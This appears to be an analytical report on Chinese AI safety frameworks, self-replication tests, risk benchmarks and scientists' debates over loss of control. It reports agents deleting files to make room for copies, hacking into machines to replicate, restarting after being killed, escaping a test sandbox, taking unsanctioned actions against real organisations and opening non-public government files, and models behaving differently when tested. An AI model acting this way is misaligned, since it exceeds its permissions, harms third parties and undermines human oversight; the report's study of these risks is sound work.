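When the target machine had too little disk space, the agent deleted existing files to make room for itself. This result is less dramatic but seems more worrying, because the agent's task was to replicate and nobody had authorized it to destroy anything. Framework 3.0 lists the same pattern under behavior deviating from expectation.

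The first study's title, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, makes too strong a claim, though not a baseless one. The Beijing wording is about ability, and after the initial instruction nothing in the process depended on human approval. The agents could presumably have done the same if something other than that instruction had started them. The claim is much weaker on assistance, since the researchers had prepared nearly everything the agents used. Companies have used a stricter threshold. OpenAI's highest risk level, which the follow-up quotes, included a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction. The Fudan agents could start working copies of themselves on machines that people had given them, which is some way short of that.

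OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their stronger models failed at parts of the replication process. The Fudan team thinks this is because those tests did not draw out the models' full abilities, and it complains that the companies published too little about their scaffolds. The Fudan task may also simply have been easier. The team did release its own scaffold, so other researchers can check.

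### Later tests in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. These rates measure success on test tasks in controlled, simplified settings, not the probability that a model could or would escape.

Using RepliBench, AISI found that the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did well at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to replicate onto the hardware and keep their access to it. The Fudan agents, which were given hardware, succeeded at replicating onto it even though they were weaker than the models AISI tested. The Fudan version of that stage was therefore probably easier.

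The two methods also support different conclusions. RepliBench tests the parts of the process separately, in a sealed environment with simulated banks and cloud providers where possible. According to AISI, a model that can't do every part probably can't replicate on its own, but a model that can do them all might still fail at the whole process. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. The Fudan test covers the whole process under easy conditions, so a success shows the process can work, while a failure might just mean the scaffold was poor.

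*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), by the American safety group Palisade Research, tested whether a model could break into a machine and then copy itself there, which neither of the other two studies did. The researchers told models to find and exploit weaknesses in other computers on a controlled network, then copy themselves onto those computers. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters moved through four virtual machines on three continents, exploiting a different weakness each time. More advanced models succeeded more often against the same targets.

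Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly" because the researchers had deliberately put the weaknesses there. He said the outcome would look much less frightening with even a medium level of monitoring. He added that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be conspicuous.

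The argument about size is strongest for the largest models. Palisade accepts that these may need specialized infrastructure, and that a rogue commercial model would first have to steal or rebuild its own weights. Both problems are less serious for a small open model. The first AI system to spread widely could therefore be a fairly modest one, and a person would probably be responsible for its spread.

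| Test | What people supplied | What the systems achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan, December 2024 | The order, scaffold and machine | A working copy on the same machine |
| Fudan, March 2025 | The order, scaffold, login details and a virtual computer | A working copy on that virtual computer |
| RepliBench, 2025 results | Separate tasks and simulated services | Good scores on early stages, weaker ones on later stages |
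| Palisade, 2026 | The order and deliberately vulnerable machines | Working copies on machines the models had broken into |

None of these tests shows a system surviving a determined attempt to remove it. The closest case is the Fudan agent that restarted after a researcher killed its process, but anyone with full control of the machine could also have disabled the restart service.

The models in all of these tests were also instructed to act as they did. The best recent evidence of how models behave without such instructions comes from an accident in July 2026, when AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, with open internet access and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Staff contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. The challenge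 did not test replication, but the incident weakens the claim that models overstep only when researchers tell them to.

### The Shanghai framework's yellow and red lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory reached its milder conclusion partly because it uses two kinds of threshold. In the framework it published with Concordia AI in July 2025, a yellow line marks an early-warning sign that calls for stronger safety measures, and a red line marks an unacceptable outcome. The assessment also covers the environment and the threat source, so a model that shows a dangerous skill on a sealed test machine does not necessarily cross the red line.

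The laboratory applied this in the July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers seven areas of risk. No model crossed a red line in any area. Most models stayed in the green zone for self-replication and for strategic deception and scheming, but certain reasoning models entered the yellow zone. No model crossed the yellow line for cyber offense or for uncontrolled AI research and development, in which AI carries out AI research without adequate human oversight.

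Under this scheme, the Fudan agents' performance would fit the yellow zone better than the red. They showed an ability that deserves precautions, but in an environment the researchers could wipe between trials. Grading it yellow also seems more useful, because developers will stop taking red lines seriously if every capable model has already crossed one and nothing has happened.

Version 1.5 of the laboratory's report, from February 2026, narrows the list to cyber offense, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It no longer covers biological and chemical risks, so most of the remaining subjects relate to loss of control. The laboratory also added tests of "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes wrong as it extends its own memory and set of tools. For example, an agent might save a shortcut that once got it past a failed check and reuse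 it in every later task. A test given before release could miss this, because the agent changes afterwards.

Version 2.0 of the framework sets specific red lines for cyber offense, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. A companion, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), adapts the framework to open-weight models. Concordia AI wrote it with Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, whose founder signed the Beijing consensus. The companion recommends that developers of open models set their warning levels more conservatively, because they can't monitor how people use a model after release.

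Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control out of the companion. They write that there is no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. This is hard to reconcile with the replication studies. The Fudan team used open models because only those models could make fully separate copies of themselves, and Palisade lists having to obtain its own weights as an obstacle for a rogue commercial system. Publishing the weights removes that obstacle, though it may not make a model more likely to try to escape, which could be what Tse and colleagues mean.

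*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a separate test suite from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, evaluates more than twenty models and covers both loss of control and self-replication. Zeng Yi, another signatory of the Beijing consensus, is a corresponding author. Several Chinese groups, some with official connections, are therefore now testing for dangers that the scientists named in 2024.

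### CAICT's benchmark and Concordia's monitoring

CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, is closer to the government than either of these testers. On 10 February 2026 it released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which it first launched in 2024. The earlier version covered content, adversarial attacks and applications. According to AI Safety in China, the new one adds tests for agents and agent platforms, for sectors such as energy and finance, and for "frontier safety". The frontier safety category includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

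Three of those four subjects overlap with TC260's descriptions of uncontrolled AI. Adding them to the benchmark is more practical than repeating the scenario in a framework, since a tester has to decide what counts as failure. But CAICT still has to run the tests and publish the results. The categories it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and its first results of the year were about agents on phones and other devices. Those agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

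In July 2025, CAICT published safety evaluations of 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that it rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. Most of CAICT's reported results are anonymous, so customers can't use them to avoid the worst models and developers face little public pressure to improve. Anonymity may make companies more willing to take part, but it would be a poor arrangement for results on deception or loss of control.

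The testers do have a way to influence official standards. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with CAICT's Wei Kai as one of the vice-chairs. AI Safety in China reports that at the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognizing each other's test results. The group's immediate priorities include grading AI applications, agent safety and safety guardrails. Self-replication is not listed among them, though a standard on agents could cover it.

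Concordia AI tracks models over time with its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 leading developers around the world and recorded a 50 percent rise in its loss-of-control index. In *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI describes honesty as an important proxy for loss-of-control risk, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or actions. Only four models scored above 80 on the MASK honesty test, and 30 percent scored below 50.

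Honesty is worth measuring, but it is only an indirect guide to the risk of losing control. A chatbot that lies to please a user gets a poor score without being any more likely to copy itself to another server. A model with a good score could still delete somebody's files to complete a task and then report it truthfully. The index is therefore better for showing a general trend than for measuring how close a particular model is to escaping control.

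In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, a finding AI Safety in China used as its headline for the first-quarter report. This difference is plausible. A developer can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse certain requests, and Chinese companies already have to do something similar for forbidden content. But training a model to refuse requests does not stop it from cheating on a legitimate task. Customers also rarely ask for a model that is honest about its own abilities.

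The safeguards that were improving had also started out uneven across models. In one of the 2025 report's safeguard tests, only 40 percent of models scored above 80, and 20 percent scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families scored consistently above 80 across all such tests. Some of the improvement may therefore be other developers catching up.

The August 2026 update was more alarming. According to its headline, the risk indices had risen "severalfold" as multiple models crossed a key threshold. However, Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, and a change of method can change an index even if the models stay the same. The update is therefore safer to use as a warning about the newest models than to compare with the 2025 figures to calculate a growth rate.

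### How far tests can reach into the official scenario

Researchers can test the first two steps of TC260's scenario, acquiring resources and self-replication, fairly well, and the results show that both are possible. They can test self-awareness only in a weaker sense that doesn't involve consciousness. Power-seeking is harder to test, because a two-hour trial on an isolated server doesn't include officials who might come to rely on the model's advice.

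Even good results on the separate steps may not show that a system is safe overall. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) defines loss of control as something that emerges only when a system has a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and a way of evading monitoring at the same time. The Fudan and Palisade tests measured capability, and the researchers supplied the motive. An honesty test is closer to measuring evasion. A model that does badly on one of these three factors might still be safe because it lacks the others, while a model with middling results on all three could be more dangerous.

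The same paper relies on contained simulations because a real loss of control would become fully observable only after containment had failed. This limit applies particularly to the last step of TC260's scenario, a contest between AI and humanity. No laboratory can confirm that an AI would win such a contest without allowing it to happen, and the successful replication trials don't show that it will happen.

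A reassuring test result is most convincing when a model fails at simple component tasks even though testers tried hard to get its best performance, as in the British approach. It is less convincing when a capable model merely behaves well, since some models recognize tests and change their behavior. The result also applies only to the model tested. Concordia AI works from outside the companies and presumably sees most models only after release. If the sudden leap that TC260 describes happened inside a laboratory, the developer would have to detect it with its own tests.

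## What prominent Chinese scientists argue

Researchers can test whether a current model copies itself, but they cannot run an experiment on an AI more capable than people. Chinese scientists who warn about such systems therefore rely on argument. None of them sets the argument out formally, but their statements fit together roughly as follows:

1. AI may come to surpass human ability in most fields, possibly by improving itself.
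2. Nobody has a proven method of keeping such a system under control.
3. If people lose control of it, they may never get it back.
4. No country can prevent this on its own.

The conclusion is that countries should cooperate on safety before such systems exist, even if this slows progress. The argument holds even if disaster is unlikely, as long as the risk is high enough to justify slowing down. None of the scientists below gives a probability of disaster in the statements discussed here.

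The scientists differ considerably in their positions and their access to officials. The table draws on conference reports, interviews and university pages from 2025 and 2026.

| Scientist | Post | Known contact with officials | Part in the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng Nanning (郑南宁) | Academician; former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University | Briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 | AI may improve itself beyond human control |
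| Zeng Yi (曾毅) | Dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance; professor at Renmin University | Gave a long interview to the Party's main newspaper | All four premises, especially the lack of a proven method |
| Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江) | Founding chairman of BAAI; visiting professor at Tsinghua | No official post reported | Harm without malice; need for cooperation |
| Andrew Yao (姚期智) | Turing Award winner; dean at Tsinghua | Met Shanghai's Party secretary with Hinton in July 2025 | Joint statements |
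| Xue Lan (薛澜) | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Took part in a safety session run by a government-backed network | Joint statements |
| Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) | Founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | No official post reported | Joint statements |

### AI that improves itself

Zheng has the closest documented contact with China's leaders. In July 2025, three months after briefing the Politburo, he gave a keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI, he said that AI was already showing a capacity for self-improvement, and that once it ran its own training, it would develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control".

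Engineers now choose the training data, start the training run and examine the result, and each step takes time and gives them a chance to notice a problem. The argument is that if an AI did this work itself, development would speed up and engineers would lose those chances.

The warning took up one slide of a talk about AI systems that understand goals and make plans. Zheng had not spoken publicly about the safety of frontier AI before, and Concordia AI does not report whether he told the Politburo the same thing. Fourteen months later, the preface to Framework 3.0 contained the question of whether AI would go beyond human prediction and control, in nearly Zheng's words. He may have influenced the drafters, or both may have followed the same debate.

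Liang Wenfeng (梁文锋), the founder of DeepSeek, expects a similar development and is trying to bring it about. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) contains extracts from his closed meeting with investors in May 2026. He described AI progress as a staircase. The step for 2025 was chain-of-thought, in which a model reasons in writing before it answers, and the step for 2026 is agents. The next should be continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its developers have trained it. After that, he said, a model might be able to do almost everything people can do and develop its own next version, a point he called a singularity.

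The exact wording is uncertain. 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, describes the source as a machine transcript that does not distinguish between speakers and includes a warning about its own errors. 姚 found no public recording and no confirmation from DeepSeek. However, 李 and 温 report that an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript. The transcript is probably a fair guide to what Liang thinks, but it is too weak a source for an argument that depends on a single phrase.

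None of the ten themes that 李 and 温 draw from the talk concerns loss of control. Liang calls "restraint" (克制) his core strategy, by which he means that DeepSeek should not try to keep all the profits of AI for itself. He is not referring to safety. So he supports the claim that AI may surpass people but does not draw the scientists' conclusion from it.

His account still makes the danger more concrete, since a model that kept learning would gradually diverge from the version inspectors had tested. The staircase is also a more useful picture than the sudden leap in Framework 2.0, because regulators could watch for continual learning and tighten the rules when it arrived.

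Wu Hequan (邬贺铨), a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gives the best-known technical reason for doubt. He said in China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026) that large models are essentially language models that calculate the most probable output, and that they lack genuine perception. If he is right, a model that writes excellent reports may still be far from understanding the world well enough to outwit people.

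This is a reasonable objection to confident predictions about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. It is weaker against worries about agents, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need human-like perception to do it. Wu was speaking about the risks of agents, and the headline shows that he also wants people to stay in control. A system with poor understanding and wide permissions is a good reason to keep people in control, even if it never surpasses human abilities.

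### Control methods that may not carry over

Zeng makes the fullest case that existing methods are inadequate. In an interview with a commentator from the People's Daily, 人民日报 (2026), he said developers can deal with short-term problems, such as leaks of private data or false information, by attacking a model, repairing the weaknesses and testing it again. The real long-term challenge, in his view, is to align superintelligence with human expectations.

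The usual alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Zeng said this would very probably not work on superintelligence. One likely reason is that people can't reliably judge work they don't understand, such as code too long for engineers to follow.

Zeng's own solution is more speculative. Because superintelligence might be self-aware, he thinks it would be safer for it to develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself than to follow values instilled by people. But this proposal makes testing harder, because he would need a way to tell real empathy from a good imitation, and a deceptive system would have reason to appear kind.

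He is more optimistic about present systems. In September 2026 he told Qingzhou Radio and Television that AI remains within human control if people guard against its risks in advance and contain those that have already appeared. He believes that strong guardrails and outside supervision would have prevented most cases of agents crossing boundaries. His claim that control methods will fail therefore applies to superintelligence, not to today's agents.

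Zeng attributes the behavior of those agents to their training data. People sometimes solve problems by immoral means, and models learn these means from the many examples on the internet. He said "the real risk" is that an agent may intend no harm to anyone but still solve a problem in an unacceptable way.

Zhang Hongjiang took a similar view at a forum in Singapore on 24 September. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI失控风险浮现 专家吁建立多层防线加强跨国合作* (2026), he called the July intrusion "quite shocking" because the model had exceeded the limits people set for it. He said that even a model without malice may do destructive things to complete a task. This counters the common objection that machines have no desires and so no motive to harm anyone.

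Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the safety company Fangcun AI, is less well known. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, he explained that a model in training can discover strategies its developers did not expect. This counts as a gain in ability in a game with fixed rules, but in real work it may lead the model to exceed limits that people set. Dong concluded that alignment during training is not enough and that operators also need outside monitoring while the model runs. He added that if AI begins to build later generations of AI, supervision may have to cover development as well as use.

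Fangcun has an obvious interest in selling assessments, but it also has some evidence. Its test of DeepSeek's version 4.1 found cases in which the model put finishing a task ahead of its operating restrictions. The same test found large safety improvements over earlier DeepSeek models, so training does help with current systems.

DeepSeek's researchers may agree with part of this. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a recent DeepSeek paper co-authored by Liang calls the behavior of agents "untrustworthy". This is weak evidence that Liang is afraid, because security engineers routinely describe code as untrusted when they mean only that it should run in isolation.

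### A failure without a second chance

The claim that failure could be permanent is supported with the least argument, although the case for slowing down depends heavily on it. If people could always recover from AI failures, they could develop AI quickly and fix problems as they appeared, as they have with cars and electrical wiring.

Zeng asserts most directly that the harm would be irreversible. He said it would be better to slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety than to rush for quick results and lead humanity into 万劫不复, an old idiom for ruin without any hope of recovery. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an English version of the interview, has "Better slow than sorry" in its headline. Zeng does not explain in these passages why recovery would be impossible.

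A sceptic can fairly ask for more than an idiom, and the missing steps are easy to supply. A system that could plan better than people would expect them to try to switch it off, and it might copy itself or gain influence before they knew they had to. Its developers would then have to correct a system that could anticipate their corrections. Permanent loss of control is possible but not certain, because the system might depend on large data centers that people could still shut down.

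In *人類能逃離存在危機嗎？*, 劉善雅 (2025), a bioethicist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, rejects pessimism about AI ruling humanity, arguing that people usually resist new things at first and then adapt, and that the calculator did not put accountants out of work. But 劉 also warns that complete reliance on AI could weaken ethics and social life until humanity declined or died out. Such a failure would be permanent even without an AI rebellion, but it would be easier to stop early than a rebellion, because people could notice their growing dependence and choose to do more for themselves.

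### Why one country's precautions are not enough

Zeng told the People's Daily that making superintelligence safe for all of humanity requires international cooperation, even if creating the first one may not. He wants an efficient international body with the power to act. He also thinks developed countries with the most advanced technology have a greater duty not to build superintelligence without rules. In July 2026 he told a seminar in Beijing that the UN was "uniquely positioned" to provide the central platform, Global Times reported. He added that high-income countries were much better prepared than others.

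An incident in Australia supports his concern about risk crossing borders. In June 2026, according to Qingzhou Radio and Television, an OpenAI agent accessed a government website for health insurance statistics without authorization and opened non-public files. OpenAI did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public email address. Australia could not have prevented this by regulating its own laboratories, although better security on the website might have helped.

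Zhang Hongjiang doesn't think anyone can count on a single country or institution to restrain itself, because countries and companies are racing to release stronger models. He wants countries to coordinate through a mechanism that puts safety ahead of competition, and he said the problem is no longer a contest between China and the United States or between companies. Competition inside China is also intense. Thorbecke cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models there.

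He said a channel for reporting AI accidents between the two countries would reduce the chance of misjudgment, but that nobody has settled how serious an accident must be before one country tells the other. The Australian case shows why they need to agree on a threshold. An agent's unauthorized access to statistics may seem too minor to report, but the government whose files it opened would probably disagree.

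Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin support the argument mainly through the joint statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yao and Xue signed the Shanghai statement of July 2025, and Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also helped found the dialogues. But a joint statement is a compromise, so it cannot show which premises each signatory finds convincing or how urgent he thinks they are.

### Scientists more worried about people

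Some prominent figures focus on the danger of people misusing AI. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, told the July 2025 conference that advanced AI could be misused in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. Concordia AI considers this significant because CAICT influences testing and standards. Zheng spoke at the same conference, within days of Yu, about the danger of AI exceeding human control. Both have good access to government.

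Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨), Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong in November 2026 that he expected models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, to reach "a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm", according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. He did not specify whether a person or the model itself would do the harm. Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month.

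Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, was mainly concerned about employment. According to Mint's *DeepSeek researcher highlights ‘massive’ problem for society*, he told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that AI might take over the rest of human work within 10 to 20 years. He wanted technology companies to act as whistleblowers and, at the very least, protect human safety. Chen was worried about how AI would affect society if it worked as intended, though his forecast comes close to saying that it will surpass human ability.

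The strongest premise on this side is that people with harmful aims already exist and can misuse current AI, while power-seeking AI is still hypothetical. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. A government with few inspectors could reasonably have them look for such misuse first.

Zhang Hongjiang replies that harm does not require malice. No criminal directed the July agents, and they had no wish to rule anyone. This doesn't prove that loss of control is more urgent than misuse, which probably does more damage on present evidence. But it means that a government cannot wait until it has dealt with criminals to consider loss of control.

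### Eric Xu and the fear of falling behind

Eric Xu (徐直军), Huawei's rotating chairman, challenged the idea of slowing down most directly. Reporters asked for his view at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2026, days after American executives had called for a slower pace. According to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, he replied that American developers have enormous computing power and may perceive risks that Chinese developers cannot. He said Chinese companies "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too.

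Xu's answer was more tentative than headlines made it sound. IT之家 summarized it, from a record that Huawei published on 5 October, under a headline saying that Chinese models are weaker and so need to speed up. Xu compared Chinese and American computing power, and said that perhaps only the American companies knew how sophisticated their models were. He did not say the American warnings were false, and he called for a balance between developing AI and managing its risks, and for making sure that AI does good rather than evil.

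Xu's strongest premise is that developers can't study behavior their models are too weak to show. A laboratory whose agents can't break out of any test environment will learn little about how to contain agents that can. Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*, reports that an Oxford researcher agreed with this premise. Liang's figures suggest how large the gap between China's models and the world's largest may be. He told investors that the largest model in the world uses about 800 billion parameters at a time, while China's largest uses only tens of billions. He added that 50 billion yuan would not be enough for DeepSeek to train a model as large as the world's largest.

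But Chinese developers had already encountered some of these risks when Xu spoke. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed a British testing sandbox in August. Developers can also learn from accidents elsewhere, as Zhang Hongjiang did from the July intrusion. More seriously, if some failures are permanent, it makes little sense to risk them in order to learn about them. Xu's advice is reasonable for failures that people can repair, and the disagreement is about whether all failures can be repaired.

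Xu also has a commercial interest in faster AI development, which would require more computing equipment. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of that equipment, and Xu said at the same event that the company could not produce enough to meet demand. This doesn't make him wrong, but he isn't a neutral judge of how much is needed.

Others object on grounds of national rivalry. Hall, Pan and Baptista report in *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques* that Chinese researchers and state media criticized American calls for a slowdown, arguing that one could preserve American companies' lead. A Chinese laboratory also cannot reliably check whether its American competitors have slowed down.

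Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, went much further in a blog post in September. He compared Anthropic reaching artificial general intelligence first to Hitler getting nuclear weapons before the Allies, according to NDTV's *Like Hitler Getting Nuclear Bomb*. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make advanced AI open and affordable. His comparison implies that such AI would be extraordinarily powerful. He fears that the wrong people will control it, but doesn't seem to consider that it might escape human control.

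In July 2025, Zheng had already partly answered the complaint that a slowdown would freeze the American lead. He warned that companies or countries might gain a temporary strategic advantage from deploying AI faster, but would probably weaken human oversight and their ability to explain what their systems do. Winning the race would gain a country little if it couldn't control the resulting AI. Zeng Yi's view that countries with the most advanced technology bear more responsibility is also compatible with helping those that are behind, since an agreement could let weaker developers catch up to an agreed level of capability while the leaders waited. The complaint is a good objection to a slowdown that treats everyone alike, but it doesn't weaken the case for caution.

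### A small group and a wider circle

Much of the published concern comes from people who know each other and attend the same events. Yao has been central to the dialogues since 2023 and appeared on a panel at the July 2025 conference, where Xue was a guest at the safety session. Journalists and foreign researchers who want a Chinese view turn to them again, so the same few opinions may look more widespread than they are. Scientists who think the danger is exaggerated have less reason to write about it or attend such meetings.

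AI safety and governance took up only a minor part of the 2025 conference. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on the subject out of more than 100 smaller forums, about the same as the 15 held the year before. At the Beijing seminar on frontier AI risks in July 2026, the speakers quoted by Global Times mostly discussed misuse, cybersecurity, leaked data and disinformation. Wang Wei, the chief operating officer of the social media company Weibo, warned that AI could disrupt "the order of public opinion". The report does not suggest that loss of control was a major concern at the seminar, though Global Times is a state newspaper and may have chosen the remarks that suited it.

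There are also signs that more people are joining the discussion. Zheng and Dong did not sign the Beijing consensus. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, 2026), a Fudan University report on superintelligence, lists people from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, Shenzhen University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's security center, told Qingzhou Radio and Television that discussions around the UN had become more specific in 2026 because people could now investigate real cases of risks they had previously explored through scenarios. The July intrusion seems to have given people outside the original group a reason to speak.

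According to IT之家, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, claimed in September 2026 that nobody in China talks about AI doom. This is literally false, since Zeng had warned of irrecoverable ruin in the country's most official newspaper that same year. It is more accurate as a description of tone, because even the worried scientists usually talk about boundaries, supervision and cooperation, and the company leaders talk mostly about computing power and cost. But different vocabulary can hide similar beliefs. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that China is further along in recursive self-improvement than many in the West realize, and that they miss this partly because Chinese researchers use other terms for it. Liang's "self-iteration" (自我迭代) seems to be an example.

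We had no survey of Chinese AI researchers to compare these scientists with, so we cannot say whether most researchers share their views or only a few do. Their examples do show that a Chinese scientist can warn publicly about loss of control and remain in good standing, and that people building the most advanced Chinese models can expect AI to improve itself without treating this as a reason to slow down.

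## Misuse and social stability in the same documents

Most of the risks TC260 lists in the three frameworks do not involve an AI escaping human control. Many are ordinary engineering problems, such as biased data and faulty code. The rest are mainly misuse and threats to social stability, but they also include a foreign government cutting off the supply of chips, which Western lists of AI risks seldom mention. China's binding rules are narrower and deal mostly with the content AI services provide to users.

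### Weapons, cyberattacks and fraud

Framework 1.0 puts weapons under "dual-use items and technologies", the export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. The English text from SESEC warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to make or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The framework recommends that developers keep sensitive data about these weapons out of the training set, cut features that people might abuse, and improve their ability to trace who ends up using a system and for what.

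A year later, Framework 2.0 explained how a non-expert might get the knowledge. China Daily quotes its warning that developers often train models on broad datasets that may include the basics of such weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Sheehan and Singer call this explanation perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern models inevitably learn dual-use knowledge in training.

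Version 2.0 explains the risk better than it addresses it. One of its countermeasures, excluding sensitive data from training, is repeated almost word for word from version 1.0. But a model that wasn't trained on any papers about nerve agents can still summarize one it finds online, and removing basic chemistry from a model would make it useless to chemists. Restricting what a system may look up, and training it to refuse, would deal with retrieval more directly. Tracing users works when a company runs the model on its own servers, but not after someone has downloaded it.

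Knowledge also matters more for some weapons than for others. A terrorist who wants a nuclear weapon still needs fissile material, which a chatbot can't supply, whereas someone trying to culture a pathogen may mainly lack the know-how. TC260 put all these weapons in one item in version 1.0 of its framework, with the same measures for each.

Cyberattacks are more prominent in 3.0 than in 1.0, where they were one of five items about cyberspace, with examples such as cracking passwords, writing malicious code and sending phishing emails. In 3.0 they have their own heading, which also covers the agents that attack without orders. One item under it is about defenders falling behind. Conventional security software often relies on fixed rules and samples of known attacks, so it has nothing to match when an attacker uses AI to rewrite a malicious program for every target. TC260 warns that such defenses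 risk "structural failure" (结构性失效) and adds that AI's uneven development is upsetting the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace. The item names no country, but the remark makes most sense as the concern of a country whose models are behind.

Wang Lihong, the CAC official who warned about sandbox escapes on 1 September 2026, made a similar point at the same press conference. According to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, Wang said frontier models' ability to find vulnerabilities had overturned the traditional logic of defense. Wang presented this and the sandbox escapes together as one of five challenges. The grouping makes technical sense, because a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities in other people's systems is also good at finding them in its own container. It also means that official concern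 about "model control" is partly concern about hackers.

Fraud gets less attention than its frequency would suggest, and Framework 1.0 does not list it by name. The closest item is the risk that realistic fake images, audio and video may get past face and voice recognition. That would cover a thief who clones a customer's voice to pass a bank's telephone check. A separate item on crime mentions terrorism, violence, gambling and drugs.

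Police cases give some idea of everyday misuse. The June 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, lists five cases that police in Shanxi province publicized, in which people used AI to make and spread rumors. It also lists a Ministry of Public Security case in which someone generated fake videos of police interviews to attract commercial traffic. These offenses are small, but they show how misuse and social stability overlap in Chinese practice, because spreading the rumor is itself the offense.

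### Open models and foreign export controls

Version 1.0 mostly treated the danger of reusing models as accidental. Developers often build products by fine-tuning a foundation model, which means training it further for a particular job, and any flaw in the original passes to the products. Version 2.0 added deliberate misuse, warning that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". For example, a gang could download a model and fine-tune it on phishing emails until it no longer refused to write them.

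The countermeasure is to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer rightly find this unsatisfying. It would help an honest company that unknowingly inherits a defect, but a criminal who deliberately removes the safeguards will not submit the modified model for assessment.

Version 3.0 classifies the weakness of open models' safeguards as an inherent risk, in the same item as its complaints about closed models. TC260 objects that the developers of closed models design the safety mechanisms alone, that outsiders can hardly audit these mechanisms, and that users cannot adjust them. These criticisms are fair, and they also suit China, whose best-known developers mostly publish their weights while their American competitors mostly do not.

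Open models are also part of TC260's response to foreign export controls. Version 1.0 warns that certain countries may use export restrictions to "maliciously" disrupt the AI supply chain, cutting off chips, software and tools. It proposes releasing AI technology under open-source terms, developing chips and software jointly, and diversifying suppliers. Restricting open models to stop criminals would weaken this defense, which may partly explain why the measures against malicious models are so mild.

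OhmyNews considers the item on export controls the most notable one in 3.0. The item is not new, but 3.0 adds services to the list of things a foreign government might cut off, which could include access to a foreign company's cloud or models. It is strange to class this as an inherent risk. Inherent risks are supposed to come from flaws in the technology, but an export ban is a decision by a foreign government and doesn't affect how well the chips already installed in Chinese data centers work. TC260 lists the item under computing facilities and their operating environment, so the reasoning is probably that a system is unsafe if its supplies can stop. That reasoning is broad enough to make a drought at a hydroelectric dam an inherent risk of AI too.

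In Framework 1.0, TC260 tells developers to comply with export controls when they supply models and algorithms abroad, so it does not object to such controls in general.

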